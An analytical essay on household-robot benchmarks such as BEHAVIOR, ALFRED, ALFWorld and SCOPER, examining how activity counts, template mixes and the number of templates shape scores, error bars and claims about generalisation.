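for pairs of BASKET and CANDLE: INSIDE(candle, basket)

"For pairs" means the program must be able to match candles to baskets one to one, so four candles in the same basket would not satisfy it.

The definition doesn't mention a particular house or any coordinates, so the simulator can build the activity in many places. It does this in five steps:

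1. It looks in the chosen house for a living room with a floor and two tables. If there isn't one, the attempt fails.
2. It picks a 3D model for each object. Some definitions name a broad category such as fruit, in which case it also picks the kind, perhaps apples or bananas.
3. It places each object so that the initial conditions hold. To make ONTOP(candle, table) true, it samples positions on the table and uses one where the candle is fully supported and touches nothing else.
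4. It sets any other properties, such as temperature or dirt. The gift baskets need none, but a chicken that has to start uncooked gets a temperature below its cooking point.
5. It checks that the goal is achievable in the resulting room.

While the agent works, the program keeps checking the goal. There are 24 ways to match four candles to four baskets, and the same goes for the cookies, cheeses and bows. The number of acceptable ways to fill the baskets is therefore:

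24 × 24 × 24 × 24 = 331,776

Each of these consists of 16 predicates. An agent that puts all 16 items into one basket satisfies one predicate for each of the four kinds of item, so its partial-credit score is 4/16, or 25%. An agent that distributes the items correctly scores 100% even if the bow is under the cheese, where the person giving the basket presumably wouldn't want it.

This sampling varies the positions of objects, the room, and the appearance and sometimes the kind of object, which are the first three of the six kinds of novelty listed earlier. The goal is always to put candles, cookies, cheese and bows in four baskets. As Srivastava and colleagues point out, one definition can produce a practically unlimited number of instances, but they all share the same goal.

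Researchers may not use much of the variation either. The public dataset comes with only one ready-made instance of each activity, and Stanford recommends these for consistent comparisons. That's sensible for reproducibility, but a researcher who uses only these instances tests one arrangement of one room per activity.

### Different ways to weight housework

Stanford's *What is BEHAVIOR-100?* states that the activities approximate the real distribution of tasks in people's everyday lives. Whether this is true depends on whether the distribution measures how long people spend on a task, how often they do it, how much they want help with it, or how difficult it is, since these measures give different answers.

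Americans spent more time preparing food and cleaning up afterwards than on any other household activity in 2025, an average of 43 minutes a day, or 36% of their time on household activities. Cleaning the inside of the home took 20 minutes, lawn and garden care 11, laundry 10, and repairs and decoration about 7.

Two activities can take a similar amount of time on average but differ in how often people do them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household Activities*, on weekdays in 2011 Americans spent an average of 0.54 hours on food preparation and cleanup and 0.52 hours on housework such as cleaning and laundry. But 54% of people did some food preparation on a given day and only 33% did any housework, because people tend to cook a little every day and clean in longer sessions.

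Suppose a robot can do everything in the first category and nothing in the second. Weighting the categories by time gives it a score of 0.54/(0.54 + 0.52), or 51%. Weighting them by the share of people who do each on a given day gives the same robot 54/(54 + 33), or 62%.

The same robot might do worse if the weights reflected what people want. *Robot Companions* (2011), a review, cites an older survey in which cooking and babysitting were among the jobs people most often refused to give a robot. The jobs they most wanted to hand over included polishing windows and cleaning ceilings and walls, which hardly anybody does every day. Attitudes may have changed, but the high ratings for scrubbing floors in BEHAVIOR-1K fit the same pattern. The ratings alone can't show whether people want to hand over the chores that take longest or the ones that feel worst, so *Why Automate This?* (2025) combines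 them with American data on time use and well-being to study the question.

Difficulty is harder to measure. Srivastava and colleagues count the predicates that an activity's goal requires, which range from 1 to 25 in BEHAVIOR-100. They also recorded people doing the activities in virtual reality, which took from under 2 minutes to over 11. Activities with more predicates generally took longer, and the count explains about 83% of the variation in time. One exception is vacuuming the floors, which has a single predicate but takes a long time because floors are large. A task that is quick for a person can also be very hard for a robot, so even a good measure of human effort might misrank the activities for an agent.

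A plain average over activities uses none of these weights. It counts every named activity equally, so cooking's influence on the score depends on how many cooking activities the designers listed. If a test had one activity for making dinner and three for putting away seasonal decorations, the decorations would make up 75% of the score. Equal weighting is a reasonable default when nobody agrees on better weights, and researchers who publish results for each activity let readers apply their own. But the average doesn't measure the share of a household's work that an agent can do.

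BEHAVIOR-1K excludes activities that involve other people, and no weighting of the remaining activities can make up for that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 2025 Americans spent 1.99 hours a day on household activities and another 0.49 hours caring for and helping members of their household. This care and help, roughly a fifth of the combined time, is largely outside the benchmark.

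The data on how people spend time and what they want are also mostly American. The European and multinational surveys helped supply candidate activities for BEHAVIOR-1K, but only people in the United States rated them. People living in a small flat without a garage, a tumble dryer or Halloween decorations would probably give a different list.

### Why 1,000, 549 and 7 are not comparable

Srivastava and colleagues compare their benchmark with others in a table that credits BEHAVIOR with 100 activities, ALFRED with 7 and VirtualHome with 549. Li and colleagues extend the table and add BEHAVIOR-1K with 1,000. The numbers are accurate in their own terms, but they count different things:

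| Benchmark | Activities in the table | What counts as one activity |
|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | 7 | A template with slots that many objects and receptacles can fill |
| Watch-and-Help | 5 | A list of predicates that can form many different goals |
| BEHAVIOR-100 | 100 | A named chore with two written definitions |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 1,000 | A named chore with one written definition |

In ALFRED, putting a hot potato on the counter and putting a hot apple in the fridge are both the activity Heat & Place, whereas laying wood floors and laying tile floors are separate activities in BEHAVIOR-100. BEHAVIOR-1K has separate activities for cleaning gold, cleaning brass, cleaning a saxophone and cleaning a glass pipe, which might well have been one template in ALFRED, with a slot for the object.

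ALFRED and BEHAVIOR-1K count activities by different rules. If every pairing of object and receptacle were a separate activity, ALFRED would have far more than seven, probably hundreds, though fewer than its 2,685 combinations of chore and room. If BEHAVIOR-1K grouped its activities into templates, it would have far fewer than 1,000. Li and colleagues don't report such a grouping, but a later benchmark gives a rough idea of one. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) sorts 15 BEHAVIOR-1K activities into four types: tidying, cleaning, packing and loading.

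The table lists 549 activities for VirtualHome, while Watch-and-Help, which runs on VirtualHome, has five. The same simulator can therefore rank far above or far below BEHAVIOR-100, depending on which set of tasks we count.

Another row of the table records whether a benchmark can generate unlimited instances without being tied to particular scenes. ALFRED has a "no" in the 2021 version and a "yes" in the 2024 version, although both list the same seven activities and 120 rooms, so the criterion evidently leaves room for judgement.

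After a fair recount, BEHAVIOR would almost certainly still be broader than ALFRED, but its lead would be much smaller than 1,000 to 7. Its activities include installing a scanner, polishing silver and preserving food, which fit none of ALFRED's templates. BEHAVIOR-100 activities also involve more objects, with 3 to 34 each compared with 2 for ALFRED.

### How many activities the researchers tested

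We also learn little about agents from a long list of activities until agents attempt them, and the original papers tested only a few. Srivastava and colleagues ran their learning algorithms on the 12 simplest of the 100 activities, with the poor results described earlier. Li and colleagues ran theirs on 3 of the 1,000: storing Halloween decorations in a drawer, throwing bottles and cups in a bin, and wiping a table with a wet cloth. Each activity took place in a single scene.

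| Agent | Decorations | Bottles and cups | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the robot's movements | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses ready-made skills | 48% | 42% | 77% |
| Chooses ready-made skills and remembers recent observations | 55% | 63% | 88% |

These success rates depended on a simplified grip, in which an object sticks to the robot's hand once all the fingers touch it. When the researchers tested the second agent with realistic grasping, it failed at all three activities. (They also tried the bottles and cups with a physical robot.)

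Li and colleagues describe these as some of the simplest activities in BEHAVIOR-1K. Their results are good evidence that the benchmark was very hard for the algorithms of the time, since agents would presumably have done no better on the harder activities. But because each agent was trained and tested on the same activity, we can't tell from these results whether agents could generalise across the 1,000 activities. The BEHAVIOR Challenge later tested agents on more of them.

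### The case for more than moving objects

Srivastava and colleagues' best argument for BEHAVIOR is that most household activities change more than the positions of objects: food gets cooked, cloths get wet and surfaces get clean. An agent that excels at moving objects may therefore be unable to do most housework. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone counts activities. On this view, it matters more that a benchmark includes many kinds of change than that it exactly matches people's schedules.

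Their experiments on activities with a single goal condition support this. The cooking results appeared earlier, and the other four activities differ just as much:

| Goal condition | Score with nothing varied | Score with positions and objects varied |
|---|---|---|
| One object is on top of another | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| An object is soaked | 1.00 | 0.925 |
| A stain is gone | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| An object is sliced | 0.15 | 0 |

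Variation hardly affected performance on soaking but greatly reduced it on stain removal, so a score for placing objects would have been a poor guide to either. The algorithms were old and each agent learned only one task, so newer systems could show a different pattern, but these results are a good reason to test each kind of change separately.

ALFRED's tasks also go beyond moving objects to heating, cooling, cleaning and slicing them. But an ALFRED agent cleans an object by putting it in a sink and turning on the tap. In BEHAVIOR-1K, different kinds of dirt need different cleaners. Rust needs something like emery paper, while paint needs a solvent. A broader benchmark can therefore reveal that an agent has only learned to rinse things, because that agent will fail to clean a rusty garden tool.

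Some of the activities are less varied than their names suggest. The gift basket activity involves only moving objects, as does the BEHAVIOR-100 example of packing lunches. Where the physics is too complicated to simulate, BEHAVIOR-1K uses rules that swap one set of objects for another. To bake sugar cookies, the agent has to gather flour, sugar, egg, butter and a few other ingredients and use the mixer and the oven. The simulator then replaces the ingredients with cookies. This tests whether the agent can carry out the steps of a recipe, but not whether it can judge if the dough is too wet.

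## How the number and mix of goal templates affect a score

A benchmark's designers decide how many goal templates to include and how many episodes to give each one. The mix of episodes changes the score because agents do much better on some templates than others. The number of templates limits how confidently anyone can use the score to predict performance on chores outside the benchmark.

### How a change of mix turns 68% into 51%

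An overall success rate is a weighted average:

score = sum over templates of (share of episodes × success rate on that template)

In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate text agent on each of ALFWorld's six templates and tested it in unseen rooms. Their results show how much each template's share of the test episodes matters. The table weights these results first by ALFWorld's own mix of test episodes, then by an invented mix for a household that mostly wants things fetched and looked at.

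| Template | Success rate | Share in ALFWorld | Share in invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 50% | 18% | 40% |
| Examine in Light | 39% | 13% | 40% |
| Clean & Place | 74% | 23% | 5% |
| Heat & Place | 83% | 17% | 5% |
| Cool & Place | 91% | 16% | 5% |
| Pick Two & Place | 65% | 13% | 5% |
| Overall score | | 68% | 51% |

The score falls by 17 points with no change in the agents. A mix with 40% heating tasks and 40% cooling tasks would raise it to 81%. ALFWorld's training mix is noticeably different from its test mix, but weighting the results by the training mix hardly changes the score (67%) because the differences happen to cancel out.

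No single agent achieved 68%. The figure describes six specialists, with somebody picking the right one for each episode, and the one agent that trained on all six templates succeeded in only 35% of episodes. The researchers also chose each specialist's best training run by its results on the unseen episodes themselves. When they picked runs by training score instead, success on Clean & Place was 39% rather than 74%, and Pick Two & Place fell from 65% to 24%. ALFWorld's mix would then give 52%, and the invented mix 39%. (Cooling rose from 91% to 100%, which shouldn't happen if the first method really found the best run, so the two sets of results probably differ in other ways too.)

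Some designers choose their weights deliberately. *RoboDojo* (2026), a robot manipulation benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, averages results within each of five ability groups and then across the groups, so that a group with many tasks doesn't dominate. Its 12 generalisation tasks make up 20% of the score, compared with 29% if every task counted equally. Both weightings are reasonable, but neither is based on how often people need the tasks done.

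### Estimating success on new templates

If an agent completes 80% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen episodes, we might want to know how it would do on more episodes of the same six templates, or on household templates in general. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for language models between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a benchmark's own questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

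The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically lands from the true value through the luck of what the test happened to include. For new templates, its square is approximately:

(standard error)² ≈ B/K + W/N

B is the variance between templates in the agent's true success rate. W is the variance within a template, which comes from chance differences between episodes. K is the number of templates and N is the number of episodes, which are split roughly equally among the templates.

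Assume that success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across templates, so B = 0.2² = 0.04. Each episode is a pass or a fail, which gives a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and leaves W = 0.12. With six templates and 134 episodes:

standard error = √(0.04/6 + 0.12/134) = √(0.0067 + 0.0009) = 0.087

The standard error is 8.7 percentage points. Ignoring the templates and treating the episodes as 134 independent chores would give √(0.16/134), or 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 63% to 97% rather than from 73% to 87%.

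The 20-point spread is assumed but realistic. The six success rates in the ALFWorld table have a standard deviation of 19.8 points. Some of that is chance, since each rate comes from only 17 to 31 episodes. Removing the chance variation leaves a spread of about 17 points and a standard error just under 8.

More episodes barely help:

| Templates | Episodes | Standard error for new templates |
|---|---|---|
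| 6 | 134 | 8.7 points |
| 6 | 1,340 | 8.2 points |
| 35 | 134 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 134 | 3.6 points |
| 134 | 134 | 3.5 points |

Running ten times as many episodes of the same six templates reduces the standard error by half a point, while spreading the original 134 episodes over 35 templates almost halves it. Treating episodes as independent is correct only in the last row, where each episode has its own template.

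Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the average number of episodes per template, about 22, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between templates, 0.04/0.16 or 25%. The design effect is then 6.3, so for this purpose the 134 episodes are equivalent to about 134/6.3, or 21, independent chores.

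Corrections of this size also occur with real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed language-model tests in which several questions share a source. One of them, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Allowing for the shared passages tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. The increase therefore depends on how much success varies between passages or, in a household benchmark, between templates.

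These methods are unreliable with very few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the type of correction Miller uses, because with fewer the calculated error tends to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals on simulated tests with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method designed for grouped data worked well. ALFWorld has six groups, so 8.7 points is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

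Robotics papers often calculate the narrower kind of error, and some state this clearly. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) explains that its plots show uncertainty from the number of trials, "not variation across tasks". *Evo-DexBench* (2026) gives a formula for a fixed set of tasks, which leaves out B. In the ALFWorld example, that approach gives √(0.12/134), or 3.0 points, which is the right error for someone who cares only about those six templates.

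### What a perfect score leaves open

Agents now come close to a perfect score on ALFWorld, as the results from Albinhassan and colleagues showed. Suppose a future agent masters all six templates completely, and call the share of all household templates that would defeat it f. If the designers had drawn their K templates at random, the chance that none of them would defeat the agent is (1 − f)^K. Setting this to 5% gives the largest value of f that the perfect score can't rule out at 95% confidence:

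f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

For six templates, f is 39%, so an agent could be unable to do 39% of household templates and still have a 5% chance of getting a benchmark with none of them. With 35 templates, f is 8%, and with 100 it is 3%. The formula leaves out the number of episodes because repeating a template that the agent is known to have mastered adds no information.

Six successes are too few to exclude a large gap, but such an agent wouldn't necessarily fail at 39% of housework and might fail at none.

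Both this limit and the standard error for new templates require random sampling, but ALFRED's designers picked goals that their simulator could run and check. Strictly speaking, neither 8.7 points nor 39% is a valid confidence statement about housework. The true share of failures could well be higher than 39%, since chores that are hard to simulate, such as folding laundry, are probably also hard for agents.

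A designer who hand-picks very different chores may cover housework better than a random draw of the same size would. This is a fair argument for BEHAVIOR but a weak one for ALFWorld, whose six templates overlap so much that they amount to fewer than six distinct tasks.

### Thirty-five templates in SCOPER

Current models perform unevenly on a newer benchmark with more templates. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take both images and text, as planners on 870 simulated household tasks. Each of its 35 templates has ten instances in houses from ProcTHOR, a program that generates floor plans, and 32 of the templates also have ten instances each in BEHAVIOR scenes. The remaining 200 tasks chain two or three of these chores. A rule-based program carries out every action, so the benchmark tests planning and observation rather than robot control.

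The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 42.1% of tasks, compared with 95.4% for people using the same interface. Its success rate on individual templates ranged from one extreme to the other:

| Scenes | Hardest template | Easiest template |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR | Find a dirty dish, wash it and put it away: 0% | Open a container that at first opens only partway: 100% |
| ProcTHOR | Cool an object and put it somewhere: 3.3% | Switch on a device: 90.0% |

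Wei and colleagues report wide variation between templates for all ten models. A range from 0% to 100% makes a standard deviation of 30 points plausible. Even with 35 templates, that variation would contribute 30/√35, or about 5 points, to the standard error when estimating a model's score on new templates.

The 2020 text agents scored highest on Cool & Place, at 91%, while Astra scored lowest on it in ProcTHOR. This is probably because cooling is a single command in ALFWorld's text version, whereas in SCOPER the agent has to work through the refrigerator steps itself and judge from images whether each one worked. A template's difficulty therefore depends on the interface as well as the chore, so template weights that raise one agent's overall score may lower another's.

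The mix matters in SCOPER too, because its overall score counts every episode equally. In the BEHAVIOR scenes, Astra succeeded in 73.8% of the 130 failure-recovery tasks, in which the agent has to fix something that goes wrong or is already wrong. It scored between 35% and 42% on the other three groups. Most of the recovery tasks have only one goal, such as opening a container, although they sound harder than the others. Leaving them out would lower Astra's BEHAVIOR score from 49.0% to about 38%.

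Wei and colleagues also built a set of memory, checking and control modules that raised one model's success rate by 18.8 points, with a 95% interval from 16.7 to 20.8. They calculated the interval by resampling individual tasks rather than whole templates. Their development tasks use the same base templates as the test, and they state that the results measure generalisation to new task instances. The interval is appropriate for that purpose, but it would probably be wider for new templates. How much wider depends on whether the modules help about equally on every template.

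### Four validation rooms in ALFRED

The same reasoning applies to anything else that many episodes share. In ALFRED, episodes share rooms as well as templates. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial robot benchmark, each job begins in the state the previous one left, so treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty.

Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, ran into this while trying to improve an ALFRED agent. They gave it a wider field of view, a way to match each view with an action, and a module for deciding whether to move or handle something. They used the unseen validation rooms to compare versions, then submitted the best one for testing in the unseen test rooms. The table compares it with two earlier systems, LWIT and ABP:

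| System | Success in unseen validation rooms | Success in unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| LWIT | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| ABP | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' system | 13.8% | 8.6% |

The new system beat ABP in validation, but its test score was barely half its validation score. ABP did better in the test rooms than in validation, so harder rooms alone don't explain the drop.

Kim and colleagues suspect that they had fitted their design to one set of rooms. The set is small, as Shridhar and colleagues put only four rooms in the unseen validation split and eight in the unseen test split. ALFRED has four types of room, so if the rooms were divided evenly, all the heating and cooling tasks in validation would share one kitchen. A system that happens to recognise that kitchen's microwave from across the room would then benefit in many episodes.

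The 5.2-point drop between the validation and test scores could be due to chance if the system's true success rate varies enough between rooms. Suppose that rate has a standard deviation of 6 points across rooms (an assumed figure). The four validation rooms then contribute 6/√4 = 3.0 points of error and the eight test rooms contribute 2.1, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores rises to about 4 points. Treating the 821 validation instructions as independent ignores this variation and gives the validation score a standard error of only 1.2 points, which makes the drop look far too large for chance.

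Selection makes this worse, because researchers who try many versions and keep the highest scorer tend to keep one that was lucky with the four rooms in ALFRED's validation split. Kim and colleagues found that success rates varied by about 3 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Their last two improvements added 2.5 and 2.0 points, so either could have been luck. They suggest ranking methods by the average score of several versions of each model. That would reduce the effect of luck in individual training runs, but the validation split would still have only four rooms.

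### What repeated episodes measure well

Running many episodes of one template is still the best way to find out how reliably an agent does that chore. Someone who wants a robot only to load the dishwasher would learn more from 100 varied dishwasher episodes than from one attempt at each of 100 chores.

Scores based on few episodes are also noisy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, calculates that ten episodes of a task give a 95% interval of about 30 percentage points either side when the success rate is near 50%. A hundred episodes reduce this to about 10 points. By the same calculation, the 39% success rate for Examine in Light in ALFWorld, which comes from 18 episodes, has a 95% interval of 16% to 62%.

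Even an average over many tasks can vary widely when each task is attempted only a few times. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation with 50 attempts at each of 54 task variants, or 2,700 episodes. When the researchers sampled only six attempts per variant, the middle 95% of overall scores ranged from 30.65 to 38.51, even though the model and tasks were the same.

A research group with a limited budget therefore has to trade variety against repetition. One sensible compromise is to repeat only the most variable tasks. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 as a robot controller, kept all 42 tasks but ran the 23 most variable ones in four layouts each and the other 19 once. These 111 episodes gave a steadier score than the 126 needed to run every task three times. The study averaged each task's episodes before computing the overall score, so the repeated tasks gained no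 extra weight.

A fixed set of templates is also better for comparing two agents than for predicting how either would do elsewhere. If both agents attempt the same episodes and find the same ones hard, subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the luck in choosing those episodes. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' question scores halves the variance of the difference if both sets of scores have equal variance.

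This helps less when agents have different strengths. On SCOPER's ProcTHOR tasks, InternVL3.5-38B scored 21.8% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 21.6%. InternVL led by 3.5 points on routine chores, but Qwen would lead by about 1 point if the benchmark excluded those chores. Gaps that small may be due to chance, but if the models' strengths differed more, the mix of templates could determine which one scores higher.

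## What high-scoring systems were built to do

A high benchmark score is only indirect evidence of how a system would handle other chores, but the system's design can sometimes show this directly. If the programmers wrote one plan for each of ALFRED's seven templates, the system can't do an eighth kind of chore, however well it does those seven. Many of the best systems on ALFRED, ALFWorld and BEHAVIOR rely on a known list of tasks, although some depend on it much more than others.

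### ALFRED: one plan for each template

*FILM* (2021) had the best ALFRED results when it appeared. Given the instruction "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", it works in five steps:

1. A small language model classifies the instruction as one of the seven templates, in this case Heat & Place.
2. Further classifiers fill the slots. The object is a potato, the receptacle is a counter top, and the potato needs slicing.
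3. The program looks up the plan for that template and inserts the slots. The result is a fixed list of subgoals: get the knife, slice the potato, put the knife down, pick up a slice, heat it in the microwave, and put it on the counter top.
4. The agent builds a map of the room from its camera images. A trained search module guesses where to look for anything that isn't on the map yet.
5. A route planner takes the agent to each object in turn, and simple rules choose the action.

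A programmer has already specified that heating involves a microwave, so the agent does not have to work out how to heat a potato. If someone asked it to wipe the table, the first step would still return one of the seven templates, and the agent would start the wrong chore.

FILM performed almost as well in new rooms as in familiar ones, completing about 24% and 26% of tasks respectively when given only the overall goal. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) notes that the leading ALFRED methods of the time built maps, as FILM does, and that some combined them with symbolic planners and separate modules to generalise better to unseen rooms. A fixed plan helps in new rooms because the steps for heating a potato are the same in every kitchen.

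The 2023 review *Visually Grounded Language Learning* criticises an earlier ALFRED model for an architecture "specifically designed and trained only for ALFRED", and says that modular systems such as FILM can do better. These systems do score higher, but FILM, with its seven built-in plans, is at least as specific to ALFRED.

Inoue and Ohashi's Prompter, from 2022, kept FILM's templates but replaced the trained search module with a language model's predictions of where people usually keep things. An agent that needs a potato, for example, might search near the fridge first. Prompter completed a little over 40% of tasks in new rooms. This was a large improvement in finding and handling objects, but Prompter added no new kinds of chore.

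During testing, ALFRED leaderboard entrants may use only camera images and instructions, not the simulator's hidden data about the test rooms. No rule prohibits building the seven templates into a program, so FILM's approach is legitimate.

More recent work on ALFRED's chores often uses general models that have no list of plans, so they could at least attempt a chore such as wiping the table. In a contest that EmbodiedBench (2026) ran from April to May 2026, general multimodal models planned chores derived from ALFRED, and the top five teams went on to a final round with held-out episodes.

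### ALFWorld: worked examples for each template

In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which prompts a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions. For ALFWorld, they wrote three worked examples for each of the six templates, and each prompt includes two from the episode's template. As with LoTa-Bench's prompt, the model therefore sees the steps for heating something else before it tries to heat a potato. The released code chooses the examples by reading the template from the episode's file name, so the model doesn't have to identify the type of chore. With the best set of examples, ReAct succeeded in 71% of the 134 unseen episodes.

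ReAct is much less restricted than FILM, since a language model will produce some plan for almost any request. But we can't tell from its ALFWorld score whether the model would have worked out the steps of a new kind of chore. Other researchers have since changed the examples in ReAct's prompt to see how much they matter.

In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed the examples. They told each model only that it was playing a text game, should reply with a single short phrase, and could try typing "help" if it got stuck. On 12 ALFWorld games, the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 75.0%, and the best reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 83.3%. Some failures may have come from trouble wording commands rather than trouble with the chores, because ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" to both impossible and badly phrased actions.

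General models from early 2025 could therefore do most of these chores without any examples of the template. The sample is small, though. A score of 83.3% is 10 games out of 12, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 95%. Cui and colleagues also think many of the models had probably seen material from the games during training.

The ALFWorld games in TALES take an average of only 5.8 actions to solve. TALES also includes 54 adventure games written for human players, which take an average of 87 actions to solve, and the best score on those was 13.4%. Current models are much stronger than the ones in that study, but the contrast suggests that ALFWorld was already among the easier text games in 2025.

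The 97.8% score reported by Albinhassan and colleagues in 2026 also depended on human-supplied knowledge of the benchmark's actions and goals. Other agents train on ALFWorld's own episodes by reinforcement learning, so they have practised every template. The TALES scores are lower, but they are better evidence that a model can work out a household procedure for itself.

### The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge: fifty tasks and no text

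Eighteen teams entered the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), which asked them to make a simulated robot perform 50 BEHAVIOR-1K activities, from turning on a radio to cooking hot dogs. The organisers supplied 10,000 training demonstrations, 200 for each activity, in which people steered the robot remotely for a total of more than 1,200 hours.

The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, started from π0.5, an openly available control policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes how the team replaced the instruction with a learned code for each of the 50 tasks. Each code is a list of 2,048 numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. To turn on the radio, the program looks up the code for that task. The model has no codes for tasks outside these 50, and a written instruction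 would have no effect because the model doesn't process text.

Larchenko and colleagues say they did this because the same 50 tasks appear in training and testing, so the challenge "requires very limited generalization".

Several other parts of the system also rely on the list. The model tracks its progress through 5 to 15 stages for each task, because a robot that has just picked up the radio sees almost the same thing as one that is about to put it back. If the gripper is fully closed at a stage where it never closed in that task's demonstrations, the program treats this as a failed grasp and opens the gripper. This rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where grasping often failed. The team also trained four versions of the model on different groups of tasks, and the program switches between them by task ID.

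The organisers' rule updates for the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) specify what could change between training and testing:

| Part of the episode | At test time |
|---|---|
| Activity and goal definition | Same as in training |
| Models of the objects | Same |
| Positions of furniture and other background objects | Same |
| Positions of the objects needed for the task | New |
| Robot's starting position | New |

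The organisers also gave the policy the task ID, so the contest tested only the first of the six kinds of novelty, new object positions. Larchenko and colleagues confirm that it did not test new types of object, the understanding of goals in language, or new tasks. The test was harder than this suggests, because the demonstrations happened to start from simpler arrangements than the test episodes did.

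The scores were low even with so little novelty. The winner fully completed 12.4% of the hidden test episodes and had a q-score of 26.0%, about half of which came from partial credit. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) shows that five of the 18 teams didn't complete a single episode.

Comet, the runner-up, also built on π0.5 but kept the written instructions. *Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a q-score of 25.1% and full success in 11.4% of the 500 hidden episodes, five fewer successes than the winner. The winner had removed the instructions, but a gap this small, between systems that also differed in many other ways, is not good evidence that removing them helped.

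Comet might be able to follow an instruction for a task outside the list, but the challenge did not test this. Qu and colleagues compared versions trained on 1, 7, 10 and 50 tasks. The single-task version succeeded on only two of the 50 tasks, and versions trained on more tasks succeeded on more. They take this as a sign that wider coverage improves generalisation. It may, but the added training tasks were also test tasks, so some of the increase would have occurred even if the robot had learned each task separately.

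### The 2026 challenge: twice the tasks, the same kind of test

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled its task list to 100, with 20,000 demonstrations in seven simulated scenes. Four of the scenes were new to the contest, but the robots trained in them before being tested there. According to the challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* (2026), test episodes vary the initial states of objects and the robot's starting pose but keep the same goal definitions.

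The organisers also published written descriptions of all 100 tasks, according to their rule updates for the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026). Teams could use or ignore these descriptions, since each corresponded to a known task.

Scores rose sharply, even though the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration. The 2026 figures in the table come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the report of the second-placed team, IF1001.

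| Team | Tasks | Hidden-test q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (2025, 1st) | 50 | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| The North Star (2026, 1st) | 100 | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| IF1001 (2026, 2nd) | 100 | 61.5% | 41.2% |
| Cyber (2026, 3rd) | 100 | 59.6% | 39.6% |
| Anyverse (2026, 4th) | 100 | 49.8% | 32.0% |
| Autolab (2026, 5th) | 100 | 49.5% | 30.9% |
| XYRobot (2026, 6th) | 100 | 48.4% | 28.9% |

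The North Star team had also entered in 2025 and came fourth with a q-score of 12.0%. The 50 added tasks weren't noticeably harder than the original ones. On the public test episodes, IF1001's system had a q-score of 58.8% on the original tasks and 63.9% on the added ones.

IF1001's model takes text as input, but it also receives a learned code for each task, and much of its improvement came from specialising in groups of tasks. Many of the 100 tasks begin with nearly the same view, including 17 that start in the same kitchen. The team sorted the tasks into 17 groups so that no two tasks in a group started in the same room, then trained an adapter, a set of extra weights added to the main model, for each group. The adapters raised the q-score from 43.4% to 49.4% and full success from 21.3% to 26.9%. The grouping requires knowing in advance which tasks the robot will face and where each one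 starts.

IF1001 also trained four adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing, using examples from many tasks. These are less tied to the task list, since a skill such as opening a door could be useful in a new chore. However, the component that decides when to use them takes the task ID as input.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from another group of entrants, gives a more direct comparison. On 50 of the tasks from 2026, one shared model had a q-score of 45.2%, while policies specialised for particular tasks reached 57.6%. The group's complete system, A²-MEAS, which adds a general model to diagnose failures and suggest corrections, scored 64.1% on the public episodes of all 100 tasks. Anyverse's entry, listed on the leaderboard under the same system name, scored 49.8% on the hidden episodes. The paper may describe a later version, but the score on hidden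 episodes is a safer guide to how the approach handles new arrangements.

### A model without text and an agent that practises

The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026. Their paper, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), describes a single model that covers all 100 tasks and still uses no text. On the 50 tasks from the previous year, its q-score was 37.1%, up from 26.0%. Possible causes of the gain include longer training, demonstrations from the added tasks and bug fixes.

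Their method starts each new task's code as a weighted average of the codes for similar old tasks. The code for freezing fruit, for example, starts from those for freezing pies, clearing food into the fridge and storing food. The model then trains on 200 demonstrations of the new task. The system can therefore gain new tasks, but each one requires more data and training, whereas a person would only need to hear the request.

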